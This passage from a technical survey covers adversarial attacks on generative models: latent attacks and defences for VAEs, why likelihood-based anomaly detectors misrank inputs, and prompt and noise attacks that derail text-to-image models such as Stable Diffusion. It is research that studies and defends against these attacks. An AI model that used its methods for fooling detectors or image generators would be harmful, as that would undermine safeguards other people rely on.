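μ(x + δ) ≈ μ(x) + J δ

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every code value with respect to every pixel. An attacker with no particular target can look for the change of limited size that makes J δ as long as possible. Kuzina and colleagues built an effective untargeted attack this way. Kos and colleagues had tried to push the code as far away as possible without a limit on the change, and their search usually failed to produce a sensible image.

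Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, combine the two factors in a formula. Since any change to the input alters the reconstruction at least slightly, they first choose a tolerance r. A VAE is r-robust to a change if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to fall within distance r of the original one. For small changes, the distance R within which this holds satisfies approximately

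R ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

Here σ_min is the smallest standard deviation of the encoder's noise, and ‖J‖ is the overall size of the Jacobian. p is the probability that the reconstruction stays within r for an unaltered input, and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard deviations. With σ_min = 0.1, p = 0.975 and ‖J‖ = 2, the bound is 0.1 × 1.96 / 2, or about 0.1. Reducing ‖J‖ to 0.5 raises the bound to about 0.39. More encoder noise raises σ_min but eventually lowers p, because it starts to spoil the reconstruction.

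### Defences

The simplest defence is the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term of the ELBO by a factor β greater than 1 and so encourages wider, more overlapping codes. This somewhat reduces reconstruction quality and gives only limited protection. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, Kuzina and colleagues found that a larger β reduced how far attacks moved the code, but the reconstructions of attacked images still looked more like the target than like the original, even at high values of β.

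Willetts and colleagues instead penalise the total correlation, a measure of the statistical dependence between the different numbers in the code. This β-TCVAE widens the codes with less damage to reconstruction. Their Seatbelt-VAE adds the same penalty to a hierarchy of codes. In a simple chain of codes the penalty brought no such gain, which they attribute to the decoder's seeing only the bottom code, so that an attacker had to manipulate nothing else. The Seatbelt-VAE's decoder uses every level, and the researchers attacked all levels at once. They also trained classifiers on the latent codes and measured their accuracy before and after an attack on the encoder:

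| Model | SVHN, before → after attack | CIFAR-10, before → after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 72% → 15% | 57% → 16% |
| β-TCVAE | 69% → 46% | 49% → 26% |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 78% → 57% | 48% → 39% |

The improvement is large, but the attack penalised distortion instead of allowing a fixed amount of it, so against a difficult model the search could end at a small, harmless change. Willetts and colleagues report that the search hardly moved from the original image when they attacked the Seatbelt-VAE on faces. They take this as a sign of robustness, but an optimiser that had got stuck would do the same.

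Changing the architecture may also help. *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) introduces the DCT-VAE, which gives the top of the hierarchy information from the discrete cosine transform, a fixed formula also used in JPEG compression. In attacks on 50 test images per dataset, its reconstructions changed less than those of a comparable deep VAE.

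Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, wanted a guarantee, not just resistance to known attacks. They limit the Lipschitz constants of the networks, meaning the most by which each can stretch the distance between two inputs. Let a be this constant for the decoder and b for the encoder's mean, and let the encoder's noise have a fixed standard deviation vector of length s. For any input, the reconstruction then stays within r with probability greater than ε, provided the ℓ2 size of the change is below

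√( (1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4s² ) / b

With a = b = 2, r = 4, ε = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the limit is √1.96 / 2 = 0.7. All these quantities can be fixed before training, while the bound of Camuto and colleagues depends on properties one has to estimate afterwards. However, the guarantee's usefulness depends on its tolerance, which in this example lets the reconstruction move almost six times as far as the input.

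Noise reduces the margin in this formula but increases it in the earlier one. Barrett and colleagues also found in experiments that the amount of noise mattered much less than the Lipschitz constants. Noise may help mainly by making the networks smoother during training, in which case it would add little once a hard limit has already made them smooth.

*Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) corrects the code when the model is in use, whereas the defences above change how the model is built or trained. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts from the encoder's code and takes random steps that favour codes from which the decoder could plausibly have produced the image. If the altered picture still looks like a 5, the decoder should be more likely to produce it from a code for a 5 than from the code the attacker induced. Like the direct search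 for codes in Schott and colleagues' classifier, this method needs more computation per image and depends on a decoder that assigns sensible probabilities to altered images.

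## Inputs that mislead density estimates

The attacked faces in Kuzina and colleagues' experiment had a worse ELBO than real ones, so a likelihood threshold might have caught them. Such a threshold assumes premise 2, that a good density model gives abnormal inputs a low likelihood. Researchers can test this premise without an attacker by training a model on one kind of image and measuring the likelihood it gives to another kind.

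### House numbers more probable than the training data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10. The model scored new CIFAR-10 photographs at 3.464 bits per dimension on average and SVHN house numbers at 2.389. A lower score means a higher likelihood, so Glow assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers than to photographs of the kind it was trained on. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average gap is a factor of about 2 to the power 3,300 in likelihood. A Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST similarly scored clothing at 2.958 and MNIST digits at 1.833.

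Almost the whole distribution of SVHN scores lay on the more probable side, so a few outliers did not cause this result. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same pattern, and averaging five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to faces. Unnatural inputs received the highest likelihoods; for example, an image of one flat colour scored 0.589 under the CIFAR-10 model.

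Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured how well a likelihood detector would separate such pairs. They used AUROC, the chance that a random image from the training distribution gets a higher likelihood than a random image from outside it. Guessing gives 50%.

| Glow trained on | Foreign images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 5.5% |
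| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.1% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 52.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 13.3% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 99.96% |

A minimum-probability threshold strict enough to reject most house numbers would also reject nearly all the photographs. Rejecting images that are too probable would work for a flow trained on photographs and tested on house numbers, but it would fail for a flow trained on house numbers, which assigns photographs lower probability.

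### Simple images

Part of the explanation is that house numbers are easy to compress. A Glow trained on SVHN itself scores them at 2.057 bits per dimension, and using the CIFAR-10 model instead adds only 0.33. The increase would have to exceed 1.4 bits per dimension for house numbers to look less probable than photographs.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the effect through variance. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average images, but SVHN pixels vary less around that average, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Let p be the model, q the foreign distribution and p* the training distribution. If q and p* have the same mean, a second-order approximation gives

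E_q[log p] − E_p*[log p] ≈ ½ Tr( H (Σ_q − Σ_p*) )

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean, and the Σs are the covariance matrices of the two datasets. Where log p curves downwards, a smaller variance means a higher average likelihood. In one dimension, data from a standard normal distribution have an average log-density of −1.42 under that distribution, while data with the same mean and a quarter of the variance average −1.04.

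For a simplified Glow whose layers stretch space equally for every image, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the trained weights are. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, and the calculation does not cover the standard Glow. But it also predicts that shrinking the variance raises the likelihood. They tested this by moving every pixel value towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both datasets rose.

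In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) attribute misleading likelihoods mainly to the complexity of the inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes one of their experiments, in which they started from random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels. Simpler images tended to have higher likelihoods.

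Diffusion models behave the same way. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) blurred 192 photographs of faces at several strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across all 1,344 pictures, the log-likelihood had a 97% correlation with how small the picture's PNG file was. Some of the blurring was extreme, which widens the range of both quantities, so the correlation may be weaker among sharp photographs alone.

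### What the layers of a flow learn

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside the flows for a mechanism. Glow and similar flows consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits the image into two parts, leaves part a alone and transforms part b using two quantities, s and t, that a network computes from part a:

y_b = ( x_b + t(x_a) ) · exp( s(x_a) )

The log-likelihood includes the sum of the s values, so training increases them. But a large s also magnifies y_b, which lowers the density of the final code unless x_b + t(x_a) is close to zero. The network therefore learns to predict x_b with −t(x_a), and an image gets a high likelihood whenever the layers can predict one part of it from the other.

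The usual design alternates visible and hidden pixels like the squares of a chessboard, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. A pixel surrounded by black is probably black, whether the picture shows a shirt or a digit. The network can therefore predict pixels accurately without learning anything specific to clothing, and large areas of one colour are the easiest to predict.

Splitting the image into a top and a bottom half removes this shortcut, but the flows learned another. The first layer predicted the bottom half badly, while later layers reconstructed the hidden half almost perfectly, even for images of digits when the flow was trained only on clothing. The first layer had encoded the top half into the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it.

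Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow can clearly separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN when it is trained to raise the likelihood of the first and lower that of the second. But their flow gave celebrity faces, which it had not been trained on, about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. Maximum-likelihood training alone does not determine which images from outside the training distribution get high likelihoods. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density, there is another that matches it on every training image and is arbitrarily high on any finite set of other images. Which of these densities a flow learns depends on its architecture and training procedure.

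Two changes helped. Adding a narrow bottleneck to the prediction network made digits less probable than clothing, but house numbers stayed slightly more probable than faces. Training the flow on features from an ImageNet classifier instead of on pixels raised the AUROC from 6% to 73% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and the AUROC rose to more than 99.9% for the other pairs of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. However, the detector then depends on a discriminative network, which an attacker can fool.

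### The choice of coordinates

These explanations all concern what a model has learned, but Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the true density would not be enough to detect anomalies reliably, because density depends on how the data are represented. Any invertible change of representation raises the density where it squeezes points together and lowers it where it spreads them apart, according to the same change-of-variables formula that gives a flow its likelihood.

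Changing the brightness scale of an image can change its density without changing the information it contains. Suppose we replace each pixel value x, between 0 and 1, with x to the power 2.2, which we can undo exactly. Near x = 0.1 this squeezes the values together and multiplies the density by 7.2, while near x = 0.9 it multiplies the density by 0.52. A flat dark image therefore gains a factor of 14 per value over a flat bright one, or 3.8 bits per dimension, which is more than the whole score of an average CIFAR-10 photograph.

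Le Lan and Dinh think an ideal detector, like an ideal classifier, should give the same result in either representation, which a density threshold does not do. They also show that a suitable change of coordinates turns almost any continuous distribution into a uniform one, in which every point has density 1 and a threshold cannot tell any point from another. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives similar examples in which a search for low-density points fails after a change of variables.

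The argument rules out a general guarantee, but a threshold may still work well in coordinates that suit the task. Choosing those coordinates requires knowing which differences matter, and pixel values are only the default. The choice affects whether a generative classifier rejects an input but not which label it assigns, because the correction for squeezing is the same for every class and cancels in Bayes' rule.

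### The most probable image is not a typical one

High density can also be a poor guide because there may be very little space where the density is high. For a standard Gaussian in D dimensions,

log p(x) = −(D/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

The density of a standard Gaussian in D = 3,072 dimensions is highest at x = 0, but nearly all samples have a norm between 53 and 58. The probability of landing in a thin shell at distance r from the centre is the density times the shell's volume. The density falls as r grows, while the volume rises in proportion to r^(D − 1), and their product peaks near r = √3072, or about 55.

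The log-density is highest at the centre, where it is −2,823, and averages about −4,359 across samples. The difference is 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm), or 0.72 bits per dimension. The log-densities of samples have a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so the centre is about 39 standard deviations above the average, and in practice no sample lands near it.

Statisticians call the region where almost all samples fall the typical set. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never occur, and a typical one has about 600 heads.

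This helps to explain how a flow can give a flat grey picture a very high likelihood but never generate one. It also illustrates Le Lan and Dinh's point, since the centre is the most probable point only in ordinary coordinates. If we describe each point by its direction and its distance from the centre, the density includes the shell's growing volume and peaks at a distance of about 55.

### The "faciest" image

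The difference between probable and typical matters in an online dispute that followed an essay by Katja Grace, which questioned arguments that advanced AI would be catastrophic. Grace used machine learning's success with human faces as an analogy for learning human values. A critic objected that a system that had learned faces would not return a normal face if asked for the "faciest possible thing".

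One commenter took this phrase to mean the point of highest density in the generator's latent space, where every latent value is zero. The commenter reported that this point produced a normal face in StyleGAN2-ADA, a generative adversarial network.

Zero is the most probable latent code, but it need not produce the most probable image. A generator stretches some parts of its latent space more than others, which changes the density according to the change-of-variables formula. A generative adversarial network also gives no likelihood for its images, so generating a face from the zero code cannot show which face is the most probable.

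Karczewski and colleagues looked for high-density images directly, in diffusion models, by changing how the model generates:

1. Start from pure noise and remove noise in the usual way, down to a chosen level.
2. From there on, leave out the random part of each step and follow only the deterministic drift.

If the data were Gaussian, this method would find essentially the most probable clean image for the noisy one. For photographs, it is an effective approximation. On CIFAR-10, at each noise level tested, none of 512 ordinary samples from the same noisy image had a likelihood as high as the image this method found.

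Switching to the second step at a high noise level produced blank images. At a moderate level it produced cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons, and at a low level it produced blurred pictures. The images found this way look unnatural, yet they are far more probable under these models than the images the models normally generate. They may not be the most probable ones that exist.

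The ordinary face at the zero code therefore does not answer the question if "faciest" means most probable as an image. Searching for the most probable image leads towards blank or blurred pictures, which are neither normal faces nor monstrous ones. Others in the dispute held that the relevant image is the one a classifier scores highest for "face". Likelihood experiments cannot settle that version of the question, because a classifier's score is not a density. Ordinary generation avoids both problems because it draws a sample rather than maximising anything.

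### Attacks on the likelihood itself

House numbers and flat colours get high likelihoods by accident. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, attacked the likelihood on purpose. They ran projected gradient descent with the log-likelihood in place of the classification loss, in two directions:

minimise log p(x + δ) for a normal image x, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

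maximise log p(n + δ) for a noise image n, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The first attack makes a normal image look abnormal, which would set off false alarms. The second would get an abnormal input past a detector. The main budget was ε = 8, evidently out of 255.

The first attack raised the score that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave a frog picture from 1.6 to 150 bits per dimension. The second lowered the score of a noise image to 4.2, not far above the average of 3.4 for real test images. A RealNVP flow trained on faces gave clean images an average score of 2.9. Ten attack steps raised this average to 14.3 and fifty steps raised it to 24.9, while random noise within the same perturbation limit raised it to 5.8.

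Pope and colleagues also analysed the simplest flow, which fits a single Gaussian to the data. If an image at the mean moves a distance ε in a direction where the data have variance λ, its log-likelihood falls by ε²/(2λ). With ε = 0.5, the drop is 0.125 nats where the variance is 1, but 1,250 nats where it is 0.0001. The best attack on such an image therefore follows the direction in which the data vary least. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so faint pixel-by-pixel noise moves an image in directions where the data vary little.

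As a defence, they trained Glow on attacked images alone (adversarial training) or on an equal mix of clean and attacked ones (hybrid training). The table gives average scores in bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 after the attack that lowers likelihoods:

| Budget ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Hybrid training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
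| 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

A few extreme cases probably dominate the average of two million, given that the frog reached only 150. Adversarial training made the likelihood far more stable but lowered it on clean images, and hybrid training recovered most of that loss. The single-Gaussian model shows why this trade-off occurs. Each round of adversarial training widens the Gaussian, making it less sensitive to small changes but a worse fit to clean data.

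These tests of the defence cover only the attack that lowers likelihoods, not the one that disguises noise. The longer attacks on RealNVP did more damage, so a more thorough search might do more damage to the retrained models too.

Whether such stability is desirable depends on the detector's purpose. Pope and colleagues treat a sharp fall in likelihood as a failure because the altered frog still looks like a frog. But Premise 2 depends on that same fall, since a density model would use it to detect an adversarial example. Song and colleagues used it to detect altered images with PixelCNN. A detector that barely responds to harmless noise may also miss a harmful change of the same size.

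### Typicality tests and later detectors

If normal images have likelihoods within a narrow range, a detector can reject images whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. Nalisnick and several of the same colleagues introduced such a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). The test flags a batch of M images if their average log-likelihood is too far above or below the average for the training distribution.

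With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches containing two images and all of those containing ten. It flagged only about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It was much harder to distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, or to distinguish celebrity faces from either dataset.

Kirichenko and colleagues object that, in most applications, inputs do not arrive in batches that are entirely normal or entirely foreign. An attacker may need only one image. The test also cannot detect foreign data whose likelihoods match those of normal data. In the Gaussian example, the point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 has a norm of √3072. Its log-density therefore equals the average, and a typicality test accepts it, although no real sample would have all its coordinates equal. An attacker can likewise aim for the normal range by raising or lowering an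 input's likelihood.

Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity instead. They compress the image with a general-purpose compressor and subtract the compressed size from the model's score, both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 4.5 under the compressor, while an image of a house number takes 2.4 and 2.6. The house number has the better raw score, but subtracting the compressor's bits from the model's gives a corrected score of −0.2 for the house number and −1.0 for the photograph. The model improves on the compressor much less for the house number, which marks it as out-of-distribution. Across a wide range of datasets and models, the corrected score did as well as or better than existing detectors.

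The correction amounts to a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the second model. Such ratios also help with Le Lan and Dinh's objection, because if both models give densities in the same coordinates, a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a related method by Ren and colleagues, which compares the model's likelihood with that of a separate model of image backgrounds.

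*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the complexity correction to diffusion models. An input's complexity strongly affects the part of the ELBO that comes from low noise levels, where the model has to restore fine detail. With this correction, the method performed comparably to the best detectors built on other generative models.

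A detector that can tell one ordinary dataset from another may still fail against an attacker. An adaptive attack would directly lower the corrected score, which images of house numbers are not optimised to do. Against a generative classifier, the attacker must also change the predicted label while keeping the score within the accepted range, which is harder than making noise pass the test.

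## Adversarial inputs to image-synthesis models

Image-synthesis models produce a picture from a typed request, or prompt, and sometimes also from another picture. Since there is no correct label to compare the picture with, a model makes an error when its picture does not match how a person would interpret the input, for instance when a request for a cat produces a street with no cat in it.

These errors also occur without an attacker. Generation starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and some of those pictures are wrong. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues measured this in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) for five kinds of object that were difficult for the models. When the prompt asked only for a photo of the object, 50.5% of the pictures from GLIDE, an early diffusion model, were unrelated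 to the object. The figure was 9.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.7% for version 2.1. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the failure rate for unaltered or randomly altered prompts.

### From prompt to picture

Most of the attacks below target Stable Diffusion, an open model that removes noise from latent codes instead of pixels. It generates a picture in four steps:

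1. A text encoder splits the prompt c into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns them into an embedding τ(c), a set of vectors.
2. The program draws a random code from a Gaussian distribution.
3. A network ε_θ(zₜ, t, τ(c)) estimates the noise in the current code zₜ, and the program removes a little of it. This step repeats, often dozens of times.
4. A decoder turns the finished code into a picture.

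The prompt c affects the picture only through its embedding τ(c). In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, the text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. If a harmless-looking change to the prompt moves its embedding a long way, the denoising network receives an embedding that no longer matches the meaning of what the user typed.

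Text has no equivalent of a change of 8/255 per pixel. Attackers usually limit the number of characters or words they change, but even one character can alter the meaning. If "cat" becomes "car", a model that produces a picture of a car has made no mistake. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, therefore adopt a rule from earlier work that the altered prompt may not contain any new English word. It is harder to ensure that attacks that replace whole words preserve the meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a study in which 56.5% of such attacks on text changed it.

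### Nonsense prompts

Some prompts are unnatural inputs, meaning nonsense strings rather than altered versions of a real request. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, found examples in the gibberish that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced in place of legible text. They asked it for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then used the gibberish in the picture as prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds.

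Daras and Dimakis suggested that the model had a hidden vocabulary, whose words seemed to combine in some pictures. When they put "eating" between the phrase for birds and the phrase for bugs, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", some of the results showed birds eating bugs. They reported that the bug phrase produced bugs or pests in only about half the pictures, and that finding phrases that worked reliably took a lot of experimentation.

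The claim attracted criticism within days. Sankaran (2022) reported in *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange ‘secret language,’ research suggests* that Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at the non-profit 80,000 Hours, added "3d render" to the bug phrase and got sea creatures and other marine subjects. A real word should keep its meaning when the style changes. Hilton thought most of the examples looked like random noise, but he accepted that the bird phrase was odd, since it gave birds every time. Daras replied with another example, "tiboer", which gave sports in about four pictures out of ten, a weak association for a word.

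The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* adds that people had picked the published pictures from many outputs, and that DALL-E 2 always produces an image, whatever string of letters it is given. The few strings that repeatedly produce the same subject still need an explanation.

Tokenisation may partly explain why "Apoploe" produces images of birds. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, points out that Apodidae and Ploceidae are the Latin names of two bird families, and that CLIP's tokeniser breaks them into fragments that "Apoploe" partly shares. The encoder may have learned to associate these fragments with birds. This is compatible with Daras and Dimakis's earlier conjecture that their phrases are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, with embeddings close to that of an ordinary word. They could not test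 the conjecture because they had access only to the generated images.

Millière then built nonsense words deliberately. One method joins pieces of words that mean the same thing in different languages. "Uccoisegeljaros", from the Italian, French, German and Spanish for "birds", produced images of birds in DALL-E 2. The other method imitates only the general look of a class of words. The invented place name "Woldenbüchel" produced views of a German or Austrian village, and "vacyloraxin" produced images that suited the name of a medicine.

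Some of these words also worked in DALL-E mini, a smaller model with a different architecture and tokeniser, but others did not. "Farpapmaripterling" produced images of butterflies in one model and mushrooms in the other, whereas "maripofarterling" produced butterflies in both. The evidence consists of sample pictures, so it does not establish how often the methods work, but it does show that a secret language is not needed to explain the results. In some cases, the model's response is close to a human one. Someone who knows some Italian and French might guess that "uccoisegeljaros" has to do with birds, and nearly anyone would take "Woldenbüchel" for a German place name.

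### Five extra characters

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, tested the text encoder's role directly. Their attacker has a copy of the encoder but never runs the image generator. The attacker takes a prompt x and adds a word of up to five characters to make a prompt x′ that solves

minimise cos( τ(x), τ(x′) )

This resembles the latent attack on autoencoders, except that the aim is to move away from an embedding. To find the characters, Zhuang and colleagues tried a version of PGD adapted to text, a greedy search, and a genetic algorithm that mutates candidates and keeps the best.

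Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten pictures for each of 20 prompts. The measure of success was the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the picture and the original prompt. It averaged 0.277 with no attack and 0.271 with five random characters. The greedy search lowered it to 0.255, PGD to 0.226 and the genetic algorithm to 0.203. Random characters therefore had almost no effect, while the genetic algorithm's suffixes lowered the score by more than three times its standard deviation across unattacked pictures. But the score comes from CLIP, the same kind of network that the attack exploits, and the experiment did not count how many pictures people judged wrong.

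One suffix, beginning "E$9", changed the generated image from a black bicycle against a brick wall to something like the robot from the film *WALL-E*. The prompt's final "wall" followed by the suffix's "E" resembles the film's title, but this explains at most part of the effect. When Zhuang and colleagues added "E", "WALLE" or "-E" instead, the scores stayed between 0.285 and 0.297, compared with 0.293 for the original prompt and 0.217 for the attack.

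They also tried to remove one object and leave the rest of the scene alone. To erase "a young man", they had ChatGPT write ten sentences ending in "and a young man", deleted those words from each, and compared the embeddings before and after. They attacked only the dimensions that shifted in a consistent direction, which at their threshold of 0.9 meant that all ten shifts had the same sign. The similarity between the pictures and the object to be erased fell from 0.229 to 0.186, compared with 0.223 for random characters.

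Later attacks need less access or aim at a more specific result. *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024) searches for prompts that produce an object or style chosen in advance. *CAHS-Attack* (2025) uses a tree search over suffix characters, without gradients from the image generator. It also attributes the fragility to the CLIP encoder, and illustrates it with a one-character typo in the prompt "a black bic)cle against brick wall". Anyone would still read the misspelt word as "bicycle", so this is close to an adversarial example in the strict sense.

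### Changing words

Attacks that add or replace whole words achieve higher success rates, but it is less clear what counts as success. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, attacked prompts for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their method has to choose words, which come in discrete units, using gradients, which need continuous quantities. It works as follows:

1. Lock the noun that names the wanted object. Give every other position a score for each word in the vocabulary.
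2. Turn the scores into a random mixture of word embeddings that is close to a single word but still has gradients.
3. Generate a picture and let a CLIP classifier label it.
4. Adjust the scores to make the correct label less likely, with penalties for clumsy sentences and for departing from the original meaning. Repeat 100 times from step 2.
5. Draw up to 100 prompts from the final scores and keep those whose pictures the classifier mislabels.

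The short prompts all consisted of "A photo of" followed by the class name, and ChatGPT wrote the long ones. Similarity in the table is the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of the original and altered prompts.

| Prompts | Success, random changes | Success, attack | Similarity, random changes | Similarity, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 79.2% | 91.1% | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Long | 41.4% | 81.2% | 0.94 | 0.84 |

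For short prompts, the search adds only 12 percentage points to what random words achieve. The gain is much larger for long prompts, but the random changes to those prompts were also milder, so the two methods did not have the same budget.

Many of the successful prompts also ask for something different from the original prompt. One attack changed "a photo of a bat" to "a photo of a bat and a ball", and Stable Diffusion drew a baseball bat, as a person might well do. Another replaced "peak" with "peafowl" in a description of a mountain, and the model drew a peafowl. When the new prompt names two things, even a perfect picture of both can count as a successful attack, because a classifier that must choose one label for a zebra beside a giraffe may choose "giraffe".

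Given the prompt "a silver salmon and a feather", an image-synthesis model drew a feather in the outline of a salmon. Du and colleagues traced this to the early steps of generation, which settle the rough shape. They started generating a salmon, soon switched the prompt to "a photo of a feather", and got a similar picture. When they switched to "magician" instead, no magician appeared, presumably because a salmon's outline doesn't suit one. They also found that some objects take shape in fewer steps than others, and they argue that the faster object can set the outline and keep the slower one from appearing.

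Ambiguous words can cause errors even in natural prompts. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) tested sentences in which the context settles the meaning, such as "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium". DALL-E 2 drew both senses of "bat" in 11 of 12 pictures, and both senses of "crane" in all 12 pictures of a crane carrying a heavy load with fish in the background. No one had optimised these prompts against the model, and a person would easily understand them.

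### Searching for natural prompts that fail

Liu and colleagues searched automatically for more failures of this kind. They require the prompt to be ordinary English that names a certain object, and they count a picture as a failure if the object is missing. The added words may change the scene in any way, because a photo of a cat should contain a cat whatever the cat is doing. This avoids much of the difficulty with Du and colleagues' measure.

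Their search builds the sentence one word at a time. LLaMA, a language model, proposes words that could follow "A photo of a cat". The search then uses gradients to find an embedding that stays near one of the proposed words and makes the cat disappear from the image. It adds the word nearest to that embedding to the prompt and repeats the process up to ten times.

An image classifier decides whether the cat is in the picture, so the search can also succeed by finding a strange-looking but genuine cat that the classifier fails to recognize. At first, most of the failures were of this type. Liu and colleagues combined several classifiers and added one trained only on the outlines of objects, which raised the share of genuine failures in a test from 32.5% to 77.5%. Three people also checked the results, and the figures in the table are based on their judgements. A search counted as successful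 if more than 10% of the pictures from its prompt were wrong.

| Model | Successful searches | Successful searches, simple greedy method | Wrong pictures per successful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 59.8% | 6.4% | 67.5% |
| DeepFloyd | 52.1% | 3.5% | 60.4% |
| GLIDE | 70.7% | not given | 76.4% |

The threshold of 10% is low, but the last column shows that a typical successful prompt made the model fail far more often than that. The most striking failures came from certain verbs. Stable Diffusion 2.1 could usually draw "A photo of a cat and fish", but when "fighting" replaced "and", 97% of the pictures had no cat. The cat was also missing from 96% of the pictures of a cat "tracking" bears and 66% of those of a cat "chasing" a dog.

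These results also suggest that the text encoder is not the only source of errors. DeepFloyd, which uses the large language model T5-XXL where Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, handled relations between words and scenes with several objects better, as one would expect if the CLIP encoder had caused errors in Stable Diffusion. But the search still succeeded about half the time on DeepFloyd. With difficult verbs, a third of DeepFloyd's pictures contained all the right objects in distorted form, which suggests that the denoising network could not draw a scene the encoder had represented adequately.

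An attacker with access to the embeddings does not need real words. When Liu and colleagues appended a single artificial token to "A photo of a cat", the model always generated a car. The new prompt's embedding was still closer to that of the original prompt (similarity 0.742) than to that of "A photo of a car" (0.546). Some of these tokens overrode many different prompts. Users cannot type these tokens, so they are better evidence of the model's sensitivity than of a practical threat.

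### Bad starting noise

The random code from which generation starts is also an input, although users rarely choose it. Liu and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and searched for a small change to this code that would spoil the picture. Ordinary PGD did poorly because the gradient fades as it passes back through the many denoising steps. They therefore fed a little of the change directly into a later step during the search, and removed this shortcut when generating the final picture. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed 80.7% of the resulting failures, compared with 12.5% for PGD. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have made the model seem much more stable than it is.

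Some of the codes produced distorted pictures, and others produced a plausible background without the object. Random sampling could plausibly produce most of these codes. Liu and colleagues tested whether the values in each code had the mean, variance and bell-shaped distribution of a standard Gaussian, and only 12.7% of their codes failed, compared with 75% of those that PGD found. The bad codes also formed connected regions rather than isolated points.

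If that is right, these failures do not fit the "pockets" of negligible probability that Szegedy and colleagues proposed for classifiers. The tests are weak evidence, though, because they depend only on the collection of values, not on their arrangement. A code with all its large values in one corner would pass, just as a point whose coordinates all equal 1 passes a typicality test. Random sampling also produced distorted and unrelated pictures, which is better evidence.

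### Newer models and sturdier encoders

*MetaLogic* (Shen, Shu and colleagues, 2025) finds failures in later generators without an optimised attack. It compares pictures from two prompts that mean the same, such as "There is a cat and a dog" and "There is a dog and a cat". If the pictures differ in which objects they contain, how many there are or where they stand, at least one is probably wrong, so the test needs no correct picture for reference. Across 1,600 images, 59% of pairs from Flux.dev and 71% from DALL-E 3 were mismatched.

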